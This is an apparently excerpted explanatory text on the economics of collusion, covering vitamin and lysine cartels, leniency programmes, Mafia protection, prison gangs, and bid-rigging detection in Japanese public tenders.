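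Igami and Sugaya estimated demand and each company's costs, then calculated what a member would earn each month by keeping to its quota (C), by overselling (D) and under competition (N). They assumed that an overselling member would earn D for three months, until the trade statistics exposed it, and N from then on. With this delay and an annual discount factor of 0.8, collusion in an unchanging market holds as long as (D − C) / (D − N) stays below about 0.95. A one-year delay would lower the limit to 0.8. In the full model, shortening the delay to one month would have made the vitamin C cartel only slightly more stable, while lengthening it to twelve months would have made the cartel impossible to sustain.

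On these estimates, vitamin C stopped meeting the condition at about the time its cartel collapsed in August 1995. Vitamins A and E and beta carotene met it comfortably until 1999.

Chinese companies began exporting large amounts of vitamin C in 1992, and more than 20 had entered the market by 1995. Demand grew more slowly after 1994. In simulations, neither change alone broke the cartel, but the two together did. Roche, the cartel's leader, had the strongest reason to leave because it had the lowest costs. When a market shrinks, the share that a low-cost company would win under competition grows, while its cartel quota stays the same.

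For example, suppose one company can make a kilogram for $5 and another for $9. Each decides how much to sell, and the price falls in a straight line as their total sales rise. If the most any buyer would pay is $30 a kilogram, the cheaper company has 63 per cent of the market under competition. If newcomers take so many customers that the most any remaining buyer would pay is $20, its competitive share of the two companies' sales rises to 73 per cent. A quota of 63 per cent, which used to match the share it could win by competing, is now smaller than that share.

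The model fits partly because Igami and Sugaya chose a discount factor that fits. They acknowledge that a value below 0.8 would have made the vitamin C cartel unstable almost from the start, and that higher values can make it almost arbitrarily stable. But the value they chose also keeps the other three cartels stable for the whole decade, which was not guaranteed. The vitamin C result also depends on the assumption that members never expected Chinese exports to keep growing. The model implies that they would not have formed the cartel if they had foreseen this growth. Records of their meetings support the assumption, since members set the quotas for 1995 as though Chinese growth would stop.

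Igami and Sugaya estimate that the vitamin C cartel cost buyers $895 million worldwide between 1991 and 1995. Producers gained $336 million, so the net loss was $559 million.

### Why cartel members keep meeting

Lysine executives flew to Mexico City, Paris, Vancouver, Tokyo and Hawaii to discuss their collusion, which patient sellers could sustain without talking, according to the folk theorem. They knew the meetings were risky, because they drew up a false agenda about animal rights and the environment and later invented a trade association as cover. They must have expected to gain a lot from meeting.

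Talking allowed the five companies to agree on terms. They argued for 16 months before settling the quotas, a process that included a factory tour and a threat. They probably could not have arrived at quotas of 84,000, 67,000 and 46,000 tons by watching one another's prices.

Talking also helped the producers interpret ambiguous events. At the California meeting, Andreas worried that customers would "cheat" them by inventing lower bids from competitors. A producer that believed such a story would cut its price, and the others would see an undercut that nobody had intended. The executives discussed how to quickly check with one another what each had really offered. Railways in the same position could only guess what a rival had offered, and a wrong guess could start a rate war.

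*Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), by David Genesove and Wallace Mullin, reports much the same from notes of the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners in the late 1920s and 1930s. The institute made the refiners' terms of business uniform so that price cuts would be easy to see, but it did not fix prices or output. At the meetings, refiners explained moves that others might take for cheating and worked out whether anyone had cheated. Some had, but the others retaliated only mildly. In the standard models, cheating never happens because everyone expects a severe response.

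A spoken threat can replace a punishment. When Takeda, the Japanese member of the vitamin C cartel, was selling too much, the three European members told it to cut back or they would leave the agreement. Takeda gave in, and they agreed on lower volumes. If the firms had been unable to talk, the Europeans would have had to start a price war to give Takeda the same warning.

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed research on cartels and concluded that successful ones invest in monitoring their members and avoid price wars where they can. Many divide the work by rank, with executives setting policy and lower managers doing the regular monitoring and haggling, as in the lysine and vitamin cartels. Cartels lasted about five years on average, but they fell into two groups, one that broke up within a year and one that lasted five to ten years or longer. New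 competitors and disputes over the terms destroyed cartels more often than cheating did, and talking helps with disputes. Some industries formed cartels repeatedly, each lasting longer than the one before, perhaps because members had learned to bargain. Levenstein and Suslow warn that the cartels studied are not a random sample, since many cartels are secret or illegal, and some studies cover only those that were prosecuted.

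Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter decides who may talk. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had students play sellers in groups of two, four, six or eight. Each seller chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100 for an identical good that cost nothing to make. The seller with the lowest price served all 300 customers, and sellers who tied for lowest shared them. From round 20 on, the game had a 5/6 chance of continuing after each round.

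In the first half of the experiment, the students could not communicate. In the second half, the same groups could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round. There were six groups of each size. The table adds the threshold discount factor, 1 − 1/n, for comparison with the 5/6 (about 0.83) chance of another round.

| Sellers | Threshold discount factor | Average selling price without talk | Average selling price with talk | Difference |
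| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

All 24 groups charged more once they could talk. In theory, groups of four sellers could have colluded without talking, but they hardly managed to. Groups of eight should have been unable to collude even when they could talk, because the chance of another round was below their threshold, yet they charged more than half the maximum price. The threshold therefore predicted the students' behaviour poorly, especially when they could talk.

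Pairs of sellers gained least from talking, since they already did fairly well without it, and groups of four gained most. If firms break the law only when talking brings them enough extra profit, explicit cartels may be more common among four sellers than among two, even though two find it easier to collude. Fonseca and Normann caution that the group size that gains most could differ in another kind of market.

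The experimenters also reversed the order for six groups of four, letting them talk first and then switching the messages off. These groups charged 89.0 on average while they could talk and 67.0 afterwards, compared with 6.0 for groups of four that had not yet talked. Practice alone does not explain this, because another six groups that never talked charged only 2.8 in the first half and 5.7 in the second. The size of the effect is uncertain, because only six groups had talked first and their prices varied widely. But if the effect holds outside the laboratory, breaking up a cartel may not bring back competitive prices. Courts that measure the harm by comparing prices before and after the breakup would then underestimate the harm.

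Real conspirators also have to consider who might later testify. In *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (1993), Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner reconstructed who had talked to whom in three American price-fixing conspiracies in heavy electrical equipment: switchgear, transformers and turbines. They found that the need for concealment shaped these networks more than efficiency did. Efficiency still mattered for turbines, which were complicated products whose prices required more centralised contact to fix. Managers who had dealt directly with many others were more likely to be found guilty, because more people could testify against them.

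### When confession becomes the best reply

In January 1999, the French company Rhône-Poulenc applied to the US Department of Justice for amnesty for its part in the vitamin cartels, and received it. Within two months, Roche and the German company BASF had pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $725 million in fines. The European Union later fined the companies more than 855 million euros, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

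Rhône-Poulenc used a leniency programme, which spares or reduces the penalty of a cartel member that confesses and supplies evidence. The United States introduced its programme in 1978 and revised it in 1993. Since then, the first company to report a cartel that the Justice Department is not yet investigating has received amnesty automatically. If an investigation has already begun, the first company to come forward may still qualify.

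In a model of a two-member cartel, V is what each member expects to gain from future collusion, beyond competitive profit, and F is the fine. If neither confesses, the authority convicts both with probability p and the cartel ends. A member that confesses first pays nothing, one that confesses second pays a fraction r of the fine, and one that never confesses pays the full fine if the other has confessed. If both decide to confess, each is equally likely to be first, so each expects to pay rF/2.

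| | The other stays silent | The other confesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay silent | (1 − p)V − pF | −F |
| Confess | 0 | −rF/2 |

If a member expects the other to confess, it should confess too, since −rF/2 is always better than −F. If it expects silence, it should confess when 0 exceeds (1 − p)V − pF, which means when

**p > V / (V + F).**

If V = 100, F = 200 and r = 1/2, the threshold is one third. At p = 0.4, silence is worth 60 − 80 = −20 even if the other member also stays silent, so confessing is better whatever the other does. Both therefore confess and expect to lose 50 each, when they would have expected to lose only 20 each if both had stayed silent. The authority has put the members in a prisoner's dilemma. Without leniency, a lone confessor would be certain to pay the full fine, so nobody would confess.

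Below the threshold, the outcome depends on trust. At p = 0.25, mutual silence is worth 25 to each member, and both can rationally stay silent. But each also has to consider that the other might panic. If q is the probability that the other confesses, confessing is the better choice when

q > S / (S + F(1 − r/2)),

where S is the value of mutual silence. With S = 25, this comes to 25/175, so a 15 per cent suspicion is enough to make a member confess. At p = 0.1, S is 70 and the suspicion has to reach 32 per cent.

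A lower V also lowers the threshold for p. If future collusion is worth only 10, a member should confess as soon as the chance of conviction exceeds about 5 per cent. Confessions may therefore come disproportionately from cartels that were already dying. The vitamin cartels that Rhône-Poulenc exposed were not dying, but their risk of conviction had risen because prosecution was imminent. Rhône-Poulenc may also have had less to lose than its partners, because it was planning to merge with the drug company Hoechst when it confessed.

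Leniency can also destabilise a cartel that nobody is investigating, because a member can undercut the others and confess at the same time. Suppose that the two brickworks from the first example each risk an expected fine of pF = 20 a week, and that they would resume colluding after paying a fine. Without leniency, an undercutter still runs the risk of a fine for that week, and the threshold discount factor is

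(D − C) / (D − pF − N) = 60/140 ≈ 0.43.

If the undercutter can confess and pay nothing, the threshold becomes

(D − C + pF) / (D − N) = 80/160 = 0.50.

With no fines, it was 0.375. In this example, amnesty for the undercutter discourages collusion more than the fine alone does.

### Whether leniency works

Nobody knows how many cartels go undiscovered, so it is hard to tell whether a leniency programme works. If discoveries increase after it starts, the authority may be finding a larger share of cartels, or there may be more to find. If discoveries decrease, the programme may have deterred cartels or failed to expose them.

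The pattern of discoveries over time is more informative. Suppose there are 300 industries. Each year, 10 per cent of those without a cartel form one, and the authority discovers 10 per cent of existing cartels. The numbers settle at 150 cartels and 15 discoveries a year. If leniency doubles the rate of discovery to 20 per cent, discoveries jump to 30 in the first year and then fall as the number of cartels shrinks. If industries keep forming cartels at the same rate, discoveries settle at 20 a year, which is above the old level. If leniency also halves the rate of formation, they settle at 12. A jump followed by a fall below the starting level therefore suggests that leniency both exposes cartels and deters them.

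Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested predictions from a model of cartel behaviour against every cartel indictment and information report that the American authorities issued over 20 years. The results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. But he compared one country before and after one reform, and the lysine investigation shows that prosecutors were catching cartels by other means in the same years. Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme had made collusion harder, but his data ended in 2003, soon after an important revision of the programme.

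In laboratory experiments, sellers generally form fewer cartels when they can report one another to an authority. But in some of these experiments, the cartels that do form charge higher prices. One possible reason is that members can threaten to report anyone who undercuts the others, a punishment that may cost them less than a price war.

*Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* used machine learning to sort messages between sellers in an experiment by topic. Sellers who faced sanctions were significantly less likely to discuss price-fixing explicitly, and average prices were lower when they were less explicit. The analysis also suggests that the risk of a fine was not the only reason sanctions hindered cartels. That fits Fonseca and Normann's results, in which sellers were much less able to collude if they had never been able to talk.

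Critics object that leniency makes it cheaper to join a cartel, because members know they can confess later and pay a smaller fine. The strength of this objection depends heavily on the size of the discounts. Suppose an investigation leads all five members of a cartel to confess, each equally likely to be first, and the full fine is 200. If the first pays nothing and the others pay half, each member expects to pay 80. If the risk of conviction was 10 per cent before the programme, it would have to rise to 25 per cent to keep the expected fine the same. If the others pay in full, each member expects to pay 160, and the risk has to rise only to 12.5 per cent. An authority can therefore meet much of the objection by giving the first confessor a large reduction and the others little or none.

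Some companies do appear in more than one cartel case. FREE Policy Briefs, a series of short papers on economic policy, cites research by Marvão that identified 89 "multiple offenders" (17 per cent) among the 510 cartel members that the European Commission fined between 1998 and 2014. These companies did not necessarily return to collusion after receiving leniency, because a company can belong to several cartels at once, as Roche did, and be fined for them one after another. A better test of the objection would count only companies that joined a new cartel after the authorities had dealt with an earlier one.

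## The Sicilian Mafia and Californian prison gangs

The lysine producers could not enforce their quotas in court, but they could sue a customer who failed to pay. Drug dealers cannot use the courts to enforce agreements or collect debts. They also cannot advertise for honest partners, and the people willing to trade with them are lawbreakers too. Even so, drugs pass through long chains of buyers and sellers, often on credit, and enough sellers get paid to stay in business.

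### Protection for sale

In *The Sicilian Mafia*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta (1993) treats the mafia as an industry that sells private protection in a society where people have little trust in one another. A Sicilian cattle breeder told him that when he sells an animal to a butcher, each expects the other to cheat, so they bring in a third man and both pay him a share of the price.

The mafioso brings repeated dealing into a sale between strangers. The breeder and the butcher may never meet again, so neither has much future trade to lose by cheating. But the mafioso guarantees such sales regularly, and if he left one cheat unpunished, his other customers would have no reason to keep paying him.

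A mafioso does not want his customers to trust each other too much. If every sale went well, a breeder and a butcher might start to deal without him. Crooked Timber (2004) summarises an essay in which Gambetta argues that mafiosi sometimes gain by brokering bad deals, because some distrust in the market keeps guarantors in demand.

Legitimate firms also buy the mafia's protection against competitors. The mafia enforced a cartel for millers near Palermo as early as 1876. Gambetta and the economist Peter Reuter later found that mafia-run cartels tend to appear in trades such as rubbish collection, where many small firms use simple technology and would struggle to collude by themselves.

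Suppose 20 rubbish haulers together earn 100 a week at the agreed price, or 5 each, and nothing under competition. Without outside help, they need a weekly discount factor of at least 0.95 to collude, and more than 0.99 if they take ten weeks to notice an undercut. Suppose instead that the mafia burns the lorries of anyone who undercuts, and the other haulers keep to the agreed price. An undercutter gains up to 95 in a week, so losing lorries worth more than 95 is enough to deter him, however little he cares about the future. If the mafia needs ten weeks to find him, the damage has to exceed 950. The haulers no longer need to fight price wars, and the mafia can also scare off new entrants. Each hauler would be willing to pay almost 5 a week for this service, so the mafia could end up with most of what the customers overpay.

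Critics object that the word "protection" flatters the mafia, because many people who pay are buying safety from the mafioso himself. Gambetta accepts that mafiosi extort, but argues that many customers get something real for their money, such as a cartel. *Should We Love or Loathe the Mafia?*, a review in Mises Daily, calls Gambetta's book excellent but says it makes one major error by likening the mafia to the private defence agencies that libertarian anarchists propose. The criminologist Letizia Paoli argues in *Mafia Brotherhoods* (2003) that mafia families are sworn brotherhoods with many purposes, of which selling protection is only one.

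Researchers also disagree about who first wanted protection. Some point to land reforms that created many new owners with property to guard. *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, by Dimico, Isopi and Olsson, uses an 1881–86 inquiry that covered all Sicilian towns, and finds that the mafia's presence was strongly related to orange and lemon growing. In both accounts the mafia sold protection, but in this one the first customers were citrus growers, who had reason to pay for guards because their fruit was valuable.

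### Signals and hostages

Criminals often have to deal with each other without a guarantor. *Codes of the Underworld* (Gambetta, 2009) examines how they identify one another and what stops them from cheating. A criminal first has to find out whether a stranger is a real criminal or a police officer. Anyone can claim to be a criminal, so criminals look for signs that an impostor would be unable or unwilling to give. For example, a gang may ask a newcomer to commit a crime, which a real criminal has little reason to refuse but an undercover officer may have to. In general, a signal separates the two if acceptance by the gang is worth the sacrifice for a real criminal but not for an impostor. Time in prison also works as a credential, because few impostors would serve years to earn it.

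Genuine criminals can still betray each other, and one safeguard is to exchange compromising information. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in 1960 with a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim promises silence, but will have no reason to keep the promise once free. The victim can make the promise believable by confessing to something shameful, or by doing something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who can then reveal it if the victim talks.

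Two smugglers can do the same by letting each other see evidence of past crimes. If one of them would gain 50 from betrayal and lose 80 from exposure, he has reason to stay loyal as long as he believes his partner would retaliate. This holds even in their last deal, when they have no future trade to lose. The exchange has to be roughly equal, because a partner who holds much more evidence than he has given can turn to blackmail. The exchange also leaves each smuggler with evidence he could later offer to a prosecutor.

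### When a gang answers for its members

In the mid-twentieth century, prisoners in California lived by an informal "convict code", which told them to pay their debts and not to inform on one another. Nobody was in charge of it. Prisoners shunned or beat a man who broke the code, and this worked because most of them knew who he was. California's prison population then grew from roughly 25,000 in 1980 to more than 160,000 in 2000.

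In *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), the political economist David Skarbek argues that gangs replaced the convict code because personal reputation fails among strangers. Prisoners want more protection than officials provide, and they want to trade in drugs and other forbidden goods. But in a large prison, a seller cannot know which buyers have defaulted before.

A small calculation shows why a group can succeed where an individual's reputation fails. Suppose buying on credit is worth 10 a month to a prisoner, he could save 50 by not paying a debt, and his monthly discount factor is 0.95. If every seller cut him off after a default, he would lose 10 × 0.95/0.05, or 190, so he would pay. If only 2 per cent of sellers heard about the default and remembered him, he would lose 3.80, so he would default.

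Suppose he belongs to a gang of 100, and the same few sellers would refuse credit to all its members if he didn't repay. The gang would lose 380 over a debt of 50, so its leaders have good reason to make him pay. With these numbers, any group of at least 14 members would lose more than the debt. The seller can therefore give him credit without knowing him, as long as he knows the gang.

Take a case in which Dan, a white prisoner, buys heroin worth $50 on credit from Luis, a member of a Hispanic gang. On Skarbek's account, the debt would go through roughly these steps:

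1. Luis asks which group Dan belongs to. He has never met Dan, but he knows that Dan's group settles its members' debts, so he hands over the heroin.
2. The payment date passes and Dan has no money. Luis does not attack him, because a fight between members of different groups could start a riot. Guards would then lock everyone in their cells, and trade would stop.
3. Luis complains to the leader of his own gang, who takes the matter to the leader of Dan's group.
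4. Dan's leader checks the claim. He can pay the $50 from the group's money and make Dan work it off, or tell Dan to get the money from his family. If Dan still does not pay, the leader can order Dan's own associates to beat him, and Luis's gang can see that they have done so.
5. Luis's gang continues to give credit to the rest of Dan's group. Dan's leader may forbid him to borrow again, and if Dan defaults repeatedly, the group may expel him, which leaves him without protection.

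The economic historian Avner Greif found a similar arrangement among medieval merchants. If a merchant defaulted abroad, the creditor's city could seize goods belonging to the defaulter's fellow citizens until they made him pay. Greif called this a community responsibility system, and *Prison Gangs and the Community Responsibility System* extends the idea to inmates.

Members also have an incentive to borrow carelessly, because the whole group is liable for their debts. Gangs therefore need to control whom they admit and what members may do, and many have elaborate written constitutions.

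### Prisons without gangs

Skarbek's theory predicts that smaller prisons, where people know one another, should manage without gangs. In *Covenants without the Sword?*, Skarbek (2016) compared prisons in Brazil, Bolivia, England and Scandinavia with men's and women's prisons in California. He concluded that the size and make-up of the prison population explain whether inmates rely on gangs or on decentralised means, such as ostracism, to keep order. Asterisk's *Why We Have Prison Gangs* gives the example of South Carolina, whose prison system is much smaller than California's. It has no dominant gangs of the Californian kind, and its social order is much like the old convict code. Besides gangs, prisoners whom officials fail to govern also often set up associations and democratic procedures, according to LSE's *When inmates make the rules* (2017).

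These comparisons fit the theory but cannot isolate the effect of size, because the prisons also differ in staffing, racial division and sentence length. Rival explanations include racial hostility, street gangs whose members brought their loyalties into prison, and court rulings that weakened the guards' control. The timing is also a problem for Skarbek's theory, because the Mexican Mafia, California's first major prison gang, formed in 1957, long before the steepest growth in prisoner numbers. He can reply that the prisons had already grown by then, and that racial hostility existed before the gangs did. Size may better explain why gangs came to dominate than why the first one appeared.

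Prisoners gain something from this order. They can buy on credit, they know the rules, and gang leaders have reason to prevent riots because, as Skarbek writes in *What prisons can teach us about economics*, "stability and peace are the key to profits". But a prisoner who would rather stay out of gang life may have to join a group, pay its dues and fight when its leader tells him to.

The Mexican Mafia also extorts money from drug dealers outside prison. The dealers pay because they expect to go to jail one day, where the gang could hurt them. In return, the gang settles disputes among dealers and protects their property. This may make the drug trade less violent, but it also makes it more profitable, and neighbours who don't want the trade have no say in the arrangement. Inside, gangs may make life safer than it would be in a huge prison where nobody enforces any rules, but evidence from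 smaller prison systems suggests that prisoners can have order without gangs.

### Partners in a lie

Gambetta and Skarbek explain how people who expect betrayal can still do business. Psychologists have instead studied whether having a partner makes people more willing to do wrong.

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of students in Germany roll dice in private, where nobody could check the results. Player A rolled and reported a number. Player B saw A's report, then rolled and reported a number too. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros, so two sixes brought them €6 each. Otherwise, both earned nothing. Each pair played 20 rounds.

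The students reported a match in more than four rounds out of five, while honest pairs would report one in about one round in six. Half of the B players reported a match in all 20 rounds, which almost never happens by chance. Other students played both roles alone, and in some pairs Weisel and Shalvi changed what B could earn.

| Arrangement | Rounds with a reported match |
| --- | --- |
| Expected from honest players | 16.7% |
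| Pairs, both earn the matching number | 81.5% |
| Pairs, B earns €6 for any match | 76.5% |
| Pairs, B earns €1 for any match | 61% |
| One person reports both rolls | 55% |
| Pairs, B earns €1 whatever happens | 41.5% |

B players lied for their partners even when they gained nothing from a match themselves. Only B could complete a match, yet changing A's pay had nearly the same effect as changing B's, so B players apparently cared how much their partners could earn. Weisel and Shalvi found similar rates of lying when they repeated the main arrangement in Britain.

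The comparison with people who played alone is less clear than it looks, because a false match paid both members of a pair but only one person who played alone. The students may have lied more in pairs because each lie did more good, not because they had an accomplice. Each arrangement also had only 20 pairs. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in *The collaborative roots of corruption?* and stressed the importance of context. FORRT's *The collaborative roots of corruption*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

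In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), including Weisel and Shalvi, combined data from 123 experimental treatments and 10,923 participants. Their measure resembles the collusion index, with 0 for honest earnings and 100 per cent for the most a group could earn by lying. On average, groups took about 36 per cent of the possible gain. The German pairs in the main arrangement took (4.28 − 0.58) / (6 − 0.58), or 68 per cent, since they earned €4.28 each per round, against €0.58 for honest play and €6 at most. Later pairs were more honest. Across 32 treatments in which both players earned the matching number, pairs reported a match in 52 per cent of rounds.

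The larger body of data supports the idea that lying spreads between partners. When A reported a six in every round, 68 per cent of B players reported a match in every round, compared with 26 per cent when A did not. Pairs in which A opened with a six took 52 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 20 per cent for other pairs. Both players also lied more in later rounds.

The meta-analysis did not confirm one of the main findings of 2015, that groups lie more when their members' pay is aligned. It also could not test whether people lie more together than alone, because it covered only groups. Data Colada's *Meaningless Means #3* (2023) raises a broader objection to a different meta-analysis of dishonesty, that an average over very different experiments may mean little. Leib and colleagues' results did vary enormously from one treatment to another.

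In the dice experiments, groups also lied less when a lie hurt another participant or a charity than when it only reduced the experimenter's budget. This limits how far the results apply to the mafia, whose victims are real people. They apply better to fraud inside a company, where the organisation bears the losses and one colleague's small lie leads to another.

### Rewards for those who testify

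Sicilian prosecutors had trouble convicting mafiosi because members kept to omertà, the rule of silence, and killed people who broke it. In a trial that began in 1969, the court acquitted all 64 defendants. Tommaso Buscetta changed this in the 1980s, when he became the first important member to break the rule. He told the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino how a commission of bosses ran Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian mafia's main organisation. At the Maxi Trial in Palermo, which ended in December 1987, the court convicted 360 of 474 defendants.

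Few members followed Buscetta's example until 1991, when Italy offered full or partial amnesty to mafia members who supplied useful evidence. A separate law that year protected witnesses. More than a thousand members have since cooperated. In *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (2013; journal version 2014), the economists Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues examined why members testify and what the reform achieved.

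The following is a simplified version of their argument. A member faces a sentence of S years and expects a court to convict him with probability p if he stays silent. If he testifies, he serves only a fraction r of the sentence but risks retaliation, which he fears as much as L years in prison. He testifies if

**rS + L < pS.**

Suppose a mafioso faces a 20-year sentence (S) and has a 50% chance of being convicted (p) if he stays silent, so he can expect to serve 10 years on average. If he testifies, he serves 30% of the sentence (r), which is 6 years, but he also risks retaliation. If he considers that risk as bad as 10 years in prison (L), testifying is equivalent to 16 years, so he says nothing. Even full amnesty would only reduce the total to 10, the same as silence. But if witness protection reduces L to 2, the total falls to 8 and he testifies. Protection can therefore persuade a member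 to testify when a shorter sentence alone can't. It has to cover relatives too. In 1993, mafiosi kidnapped the 12-year-old son of Santino Di Matteo, a member who had started to testify, and they killed the boy in 1996.

The formula also shows why few members testify when courts are weak. If p falls to 0.3, the expected sentence for staying silent is only 6 years, and even the protected member stays quiet. Acconcia and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2007, fewer members came forward in the districts and years in which courts acquitted more mafia defendants, at least in the ten districts where the mafias were strongest.

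Corporate leniency encourages firms of equal standing to race to confess first, but a mafia has bosses and soldiers. The Italian leniency law works mainly by getting soldiers to testify against the bosses who gave them orders. Several of the most powerful bosses, including Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano, refused to cooperate despite life sentences. Like corporate leniency, the law can also make recruitment cheaper. For example, if a recruit faces 8 years in prison instead of 10, a boss can hire him for less.

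Acconcia and colleagues used murders to measure deterrence because police nearly always discover them. Mafia murders in Italy rose to 719 in 1991 and fell to 119 by 2007. Robberies and kidnappings unrelated to the mafia did not fall in the same way. It is hard to tell how much of the fall in murders the reform caused, because Italy was also fighting the mafia in other ways in the same years. After Cosa Nostra murdered Falcone and Borsellino in 1992, the government imposed a much harsher prison regime on mafiosi, and police arrested Riina in January 1993. Mafiosi may also kill less when they have settled how to divide the business, so fewer murders may mean that, as in a cartel, their agreement is working.

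Reggio Calabria gives a further reason to doubt that testimony explains the fall in murders. Murders fell sharply in that province too, but few members of the local mafia, the 'Ndrangheta, had agreed to testify, and a war among its clans had ended in 1991. Acconcia and colleagues argue that separate mafia wars were unlikely to end at the same time in all the main provinces, but in Reggio Calabria peace explains the fall at least as well as testimony does.

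The evidence on prosecutions is somewhat better. Prosecutors can open cases that the police have not reported, for instance when a witness tells them about other crimes. After 1991, prosecutions for mafia association rose to about twice the number of crimes reported by police. For ordinary criminal association, whose members the law did not reward, the ratio stayed near one. Acconcia and colleagues acknowledge that a shift of resources or more aggressive prosecutors could have contributed, and that they lack the local data from before 1991 needed to settle this.

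At the end of 2008, only 95 of the 833 people in the protection programme were former members of the 'Ndrangheta. The 'Ndrangheta recruits among blood relatives, so a member who testifies may send his own father or brothers to prison. In the model, the state has to offer members of such a close group more than full amnesty, such as payment as well.

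## Rigged tenders for Japanese public works

When no member of a conspiracy will testify, investigators need evidence that the members cannot avoid leaving. Firms that rig public tenders leave it whenever they bid, because the buyer records every price and often publishes it. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) puts public purchasing at about 12 per cent of national GDP on average, so the sums at stake are large.

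In a sealed-bid tender, each firm names a price without seeing the others' prices. The lowest bidder wins the contract and receives the price it named, as long as that price doesn't exceed the buyer's ceiling, called the reserve price.

### How a ring shares out contracts

Suppose a town wants a bridge repaired and will pay at most 100 million yen. Several firms could each do the work for about 80 million, and if they competed, the winning bid might be 85 million. Instead, they form a bidding ring and choose the winner beforehand. That firm bids 97 million, and the others submit "cover bids" of 98 or 99 million to make the tender look competitive. The town pays 12 million yen more than it would have if the firms had competed.

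In the Japanese construction rings that courts have described, usually only the designated winner paid for an estimate of the project's cost. The other members had to avoid winning by accident, because they would then have had to build a project whose cost they had not estimated.

Rings often divide the gains by taking turns. Ishii (2007), in *Collusion in Repeated Procurement Auction*, studied road-paving tenders in Ibaraki City, Osaka, and found that the ring tended to pick a firm that had gone a long time without a contract and had won little in the past. Other rings give each contract to the firm that held it before. Dairies around Cincinnati, Ohio, did this with school milk contracts in the 1980s.

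Taking turns requires more patience than sharing every sale. Suppose n firms rotate contracts that each yield the same profit, and any undercut ends the ring and all future profit. The firm most tempted to cheat is the latest winner, whose next turn is n − 1 tenders away. If it waits, its future turns are worth δⁿ⁻¹ / (1 − δⁿ) times the profit on one contract, where δ is the discount factor from one tender to the next. If it slightly undercuts the designated winner, it earns that profit once, immediately. It therefore waits if

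**δⁿ⁻¹ + δⁿ ≥ 1.**

The threshold is about 0.62 for two firms and 0.93 for ten, compared with 0.50 and 0.90 for sellers who share every sale. When tenders are frequent, even ten firms can meet the threshold.

Ring members can easily spot cheating because many public buyers publish all the bids after a tender. A contractor that undercuts the ring also exposes itself by winning, whereas a railway could hide a discount from its partners. Outsiders are harder to control, and Ishii found that the paving ring's occasional price wars broke out when potential outsiders took part.

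Confession is the other way to discover a ring, but it does not always lead to prosecution. In 1997, Sakae Hirashima, a former executive of the builder Obayashi, told the Japan Fair Trade Commission that he had helped allocate more than $50 billion of construction work in 1996 alone. He implicated more than 150 firms, and the commission charged none of them.

### When every bid is too high

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, looked for bidding rings in about 42,000 tenders for Japanese government construction projects, together worth about $40 billion. The government kept its price ceiling secret. If every bid exceeded it, officials announced the lowest bid, without naming the bidder, and asked the same firms to bid again, typically 30 minutes later. If all the new bids were too high, there was a third round. About a fifth of tenders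 went to a second round.

A bidding ring has to ensure that its designated winner bids lowest in every round. In a 2014 draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi examined 8,089 tenders that went to a second round and had at least five bidders. The firm with the lowest first-round bid was also lowest in the second round 96.7 per cent of the time, while the first-round runner-up became the lowest bidder in only 1.6 per cent of cases.

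This could happen without collusion if the lowest bidder had the lowest costs. Kawai and Nakabayashi therefore looked at firms whose first bids differed by less than 1 per cent of the ceiling. If two such firms are competing, they probably have similar costs, and which of them bid slightly lower is mostly luck, so they should change places about half the time in the next round.

| Firms with nearly equal first bids | Tenders | Second firm matched or beaten by the third, or first by the second, in round two |
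| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest and second-lowest | 2,160 | 56 (2.6%) |
| Second- and third-lowest | 5,218 | 2,555 (49.0%) |

The second- and third-lowest bidders changed places about as often as competition predicts, so firms whose bids are within 1 per cent of each other are comparable. Only the lowest bidder kept its position, although the runner-up should, if anything, have had an advantage, because it learned from the announcement that it had narrowly lost, while the lowest bidder did not know that anyone was close behind.

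Runners-up also often lost the second round by a tiny margin but almost never won it by a tiny margin. If firms did not know each other's bids, narrow wins and narrow losses would be about equally common. Among runners-up whose first bid was within 5 per cent of the lowest, cutting the second bid by 0.5 per cent would have raised the chance of winning the contract from 1.41 to 3.75 per cent. This would have been profitable unless their profit margin on the job was below about 0.8 per cent. Firms that went on to cut their bids by 10 per cent or more in the third round are very unlikely to have had such thin margins, yet they showed the same pattern.

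The commission prosecuted four rings during the period, and their bids had the same pattern, though three of them had fewer than 20 usable tenders. One ring, which supplied prestressed concrete, had a written rule for second bids in the Kansai region. For contracts worth between 100 million and 500 million yen, the designated winner had to bid below 97 per cent of its first bid, and the others had to stay above that level. If the winner's first bid was 200 million yen, for example, its second had to be below 194 million and the others' had to be above it. Officials announced the lowest bid, so every member could calculate the threshold.

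Kawai and Nakabayashi identified more than 1,000 firms whose bidding was inconsistent with competition. These firms won about 15,000 projects, or 37 per cent of the total. Some of those projects may have been won competitively, since a firm can collude in one tender and compete in another. In their 2014 draft, they also flagged about 1,000 firms, but those firms had won only about a fifth of all projects, so the estimated extent of collusion seems to depend on how the test is built. The evidence that collusion was widespread is much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

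### Missing bids

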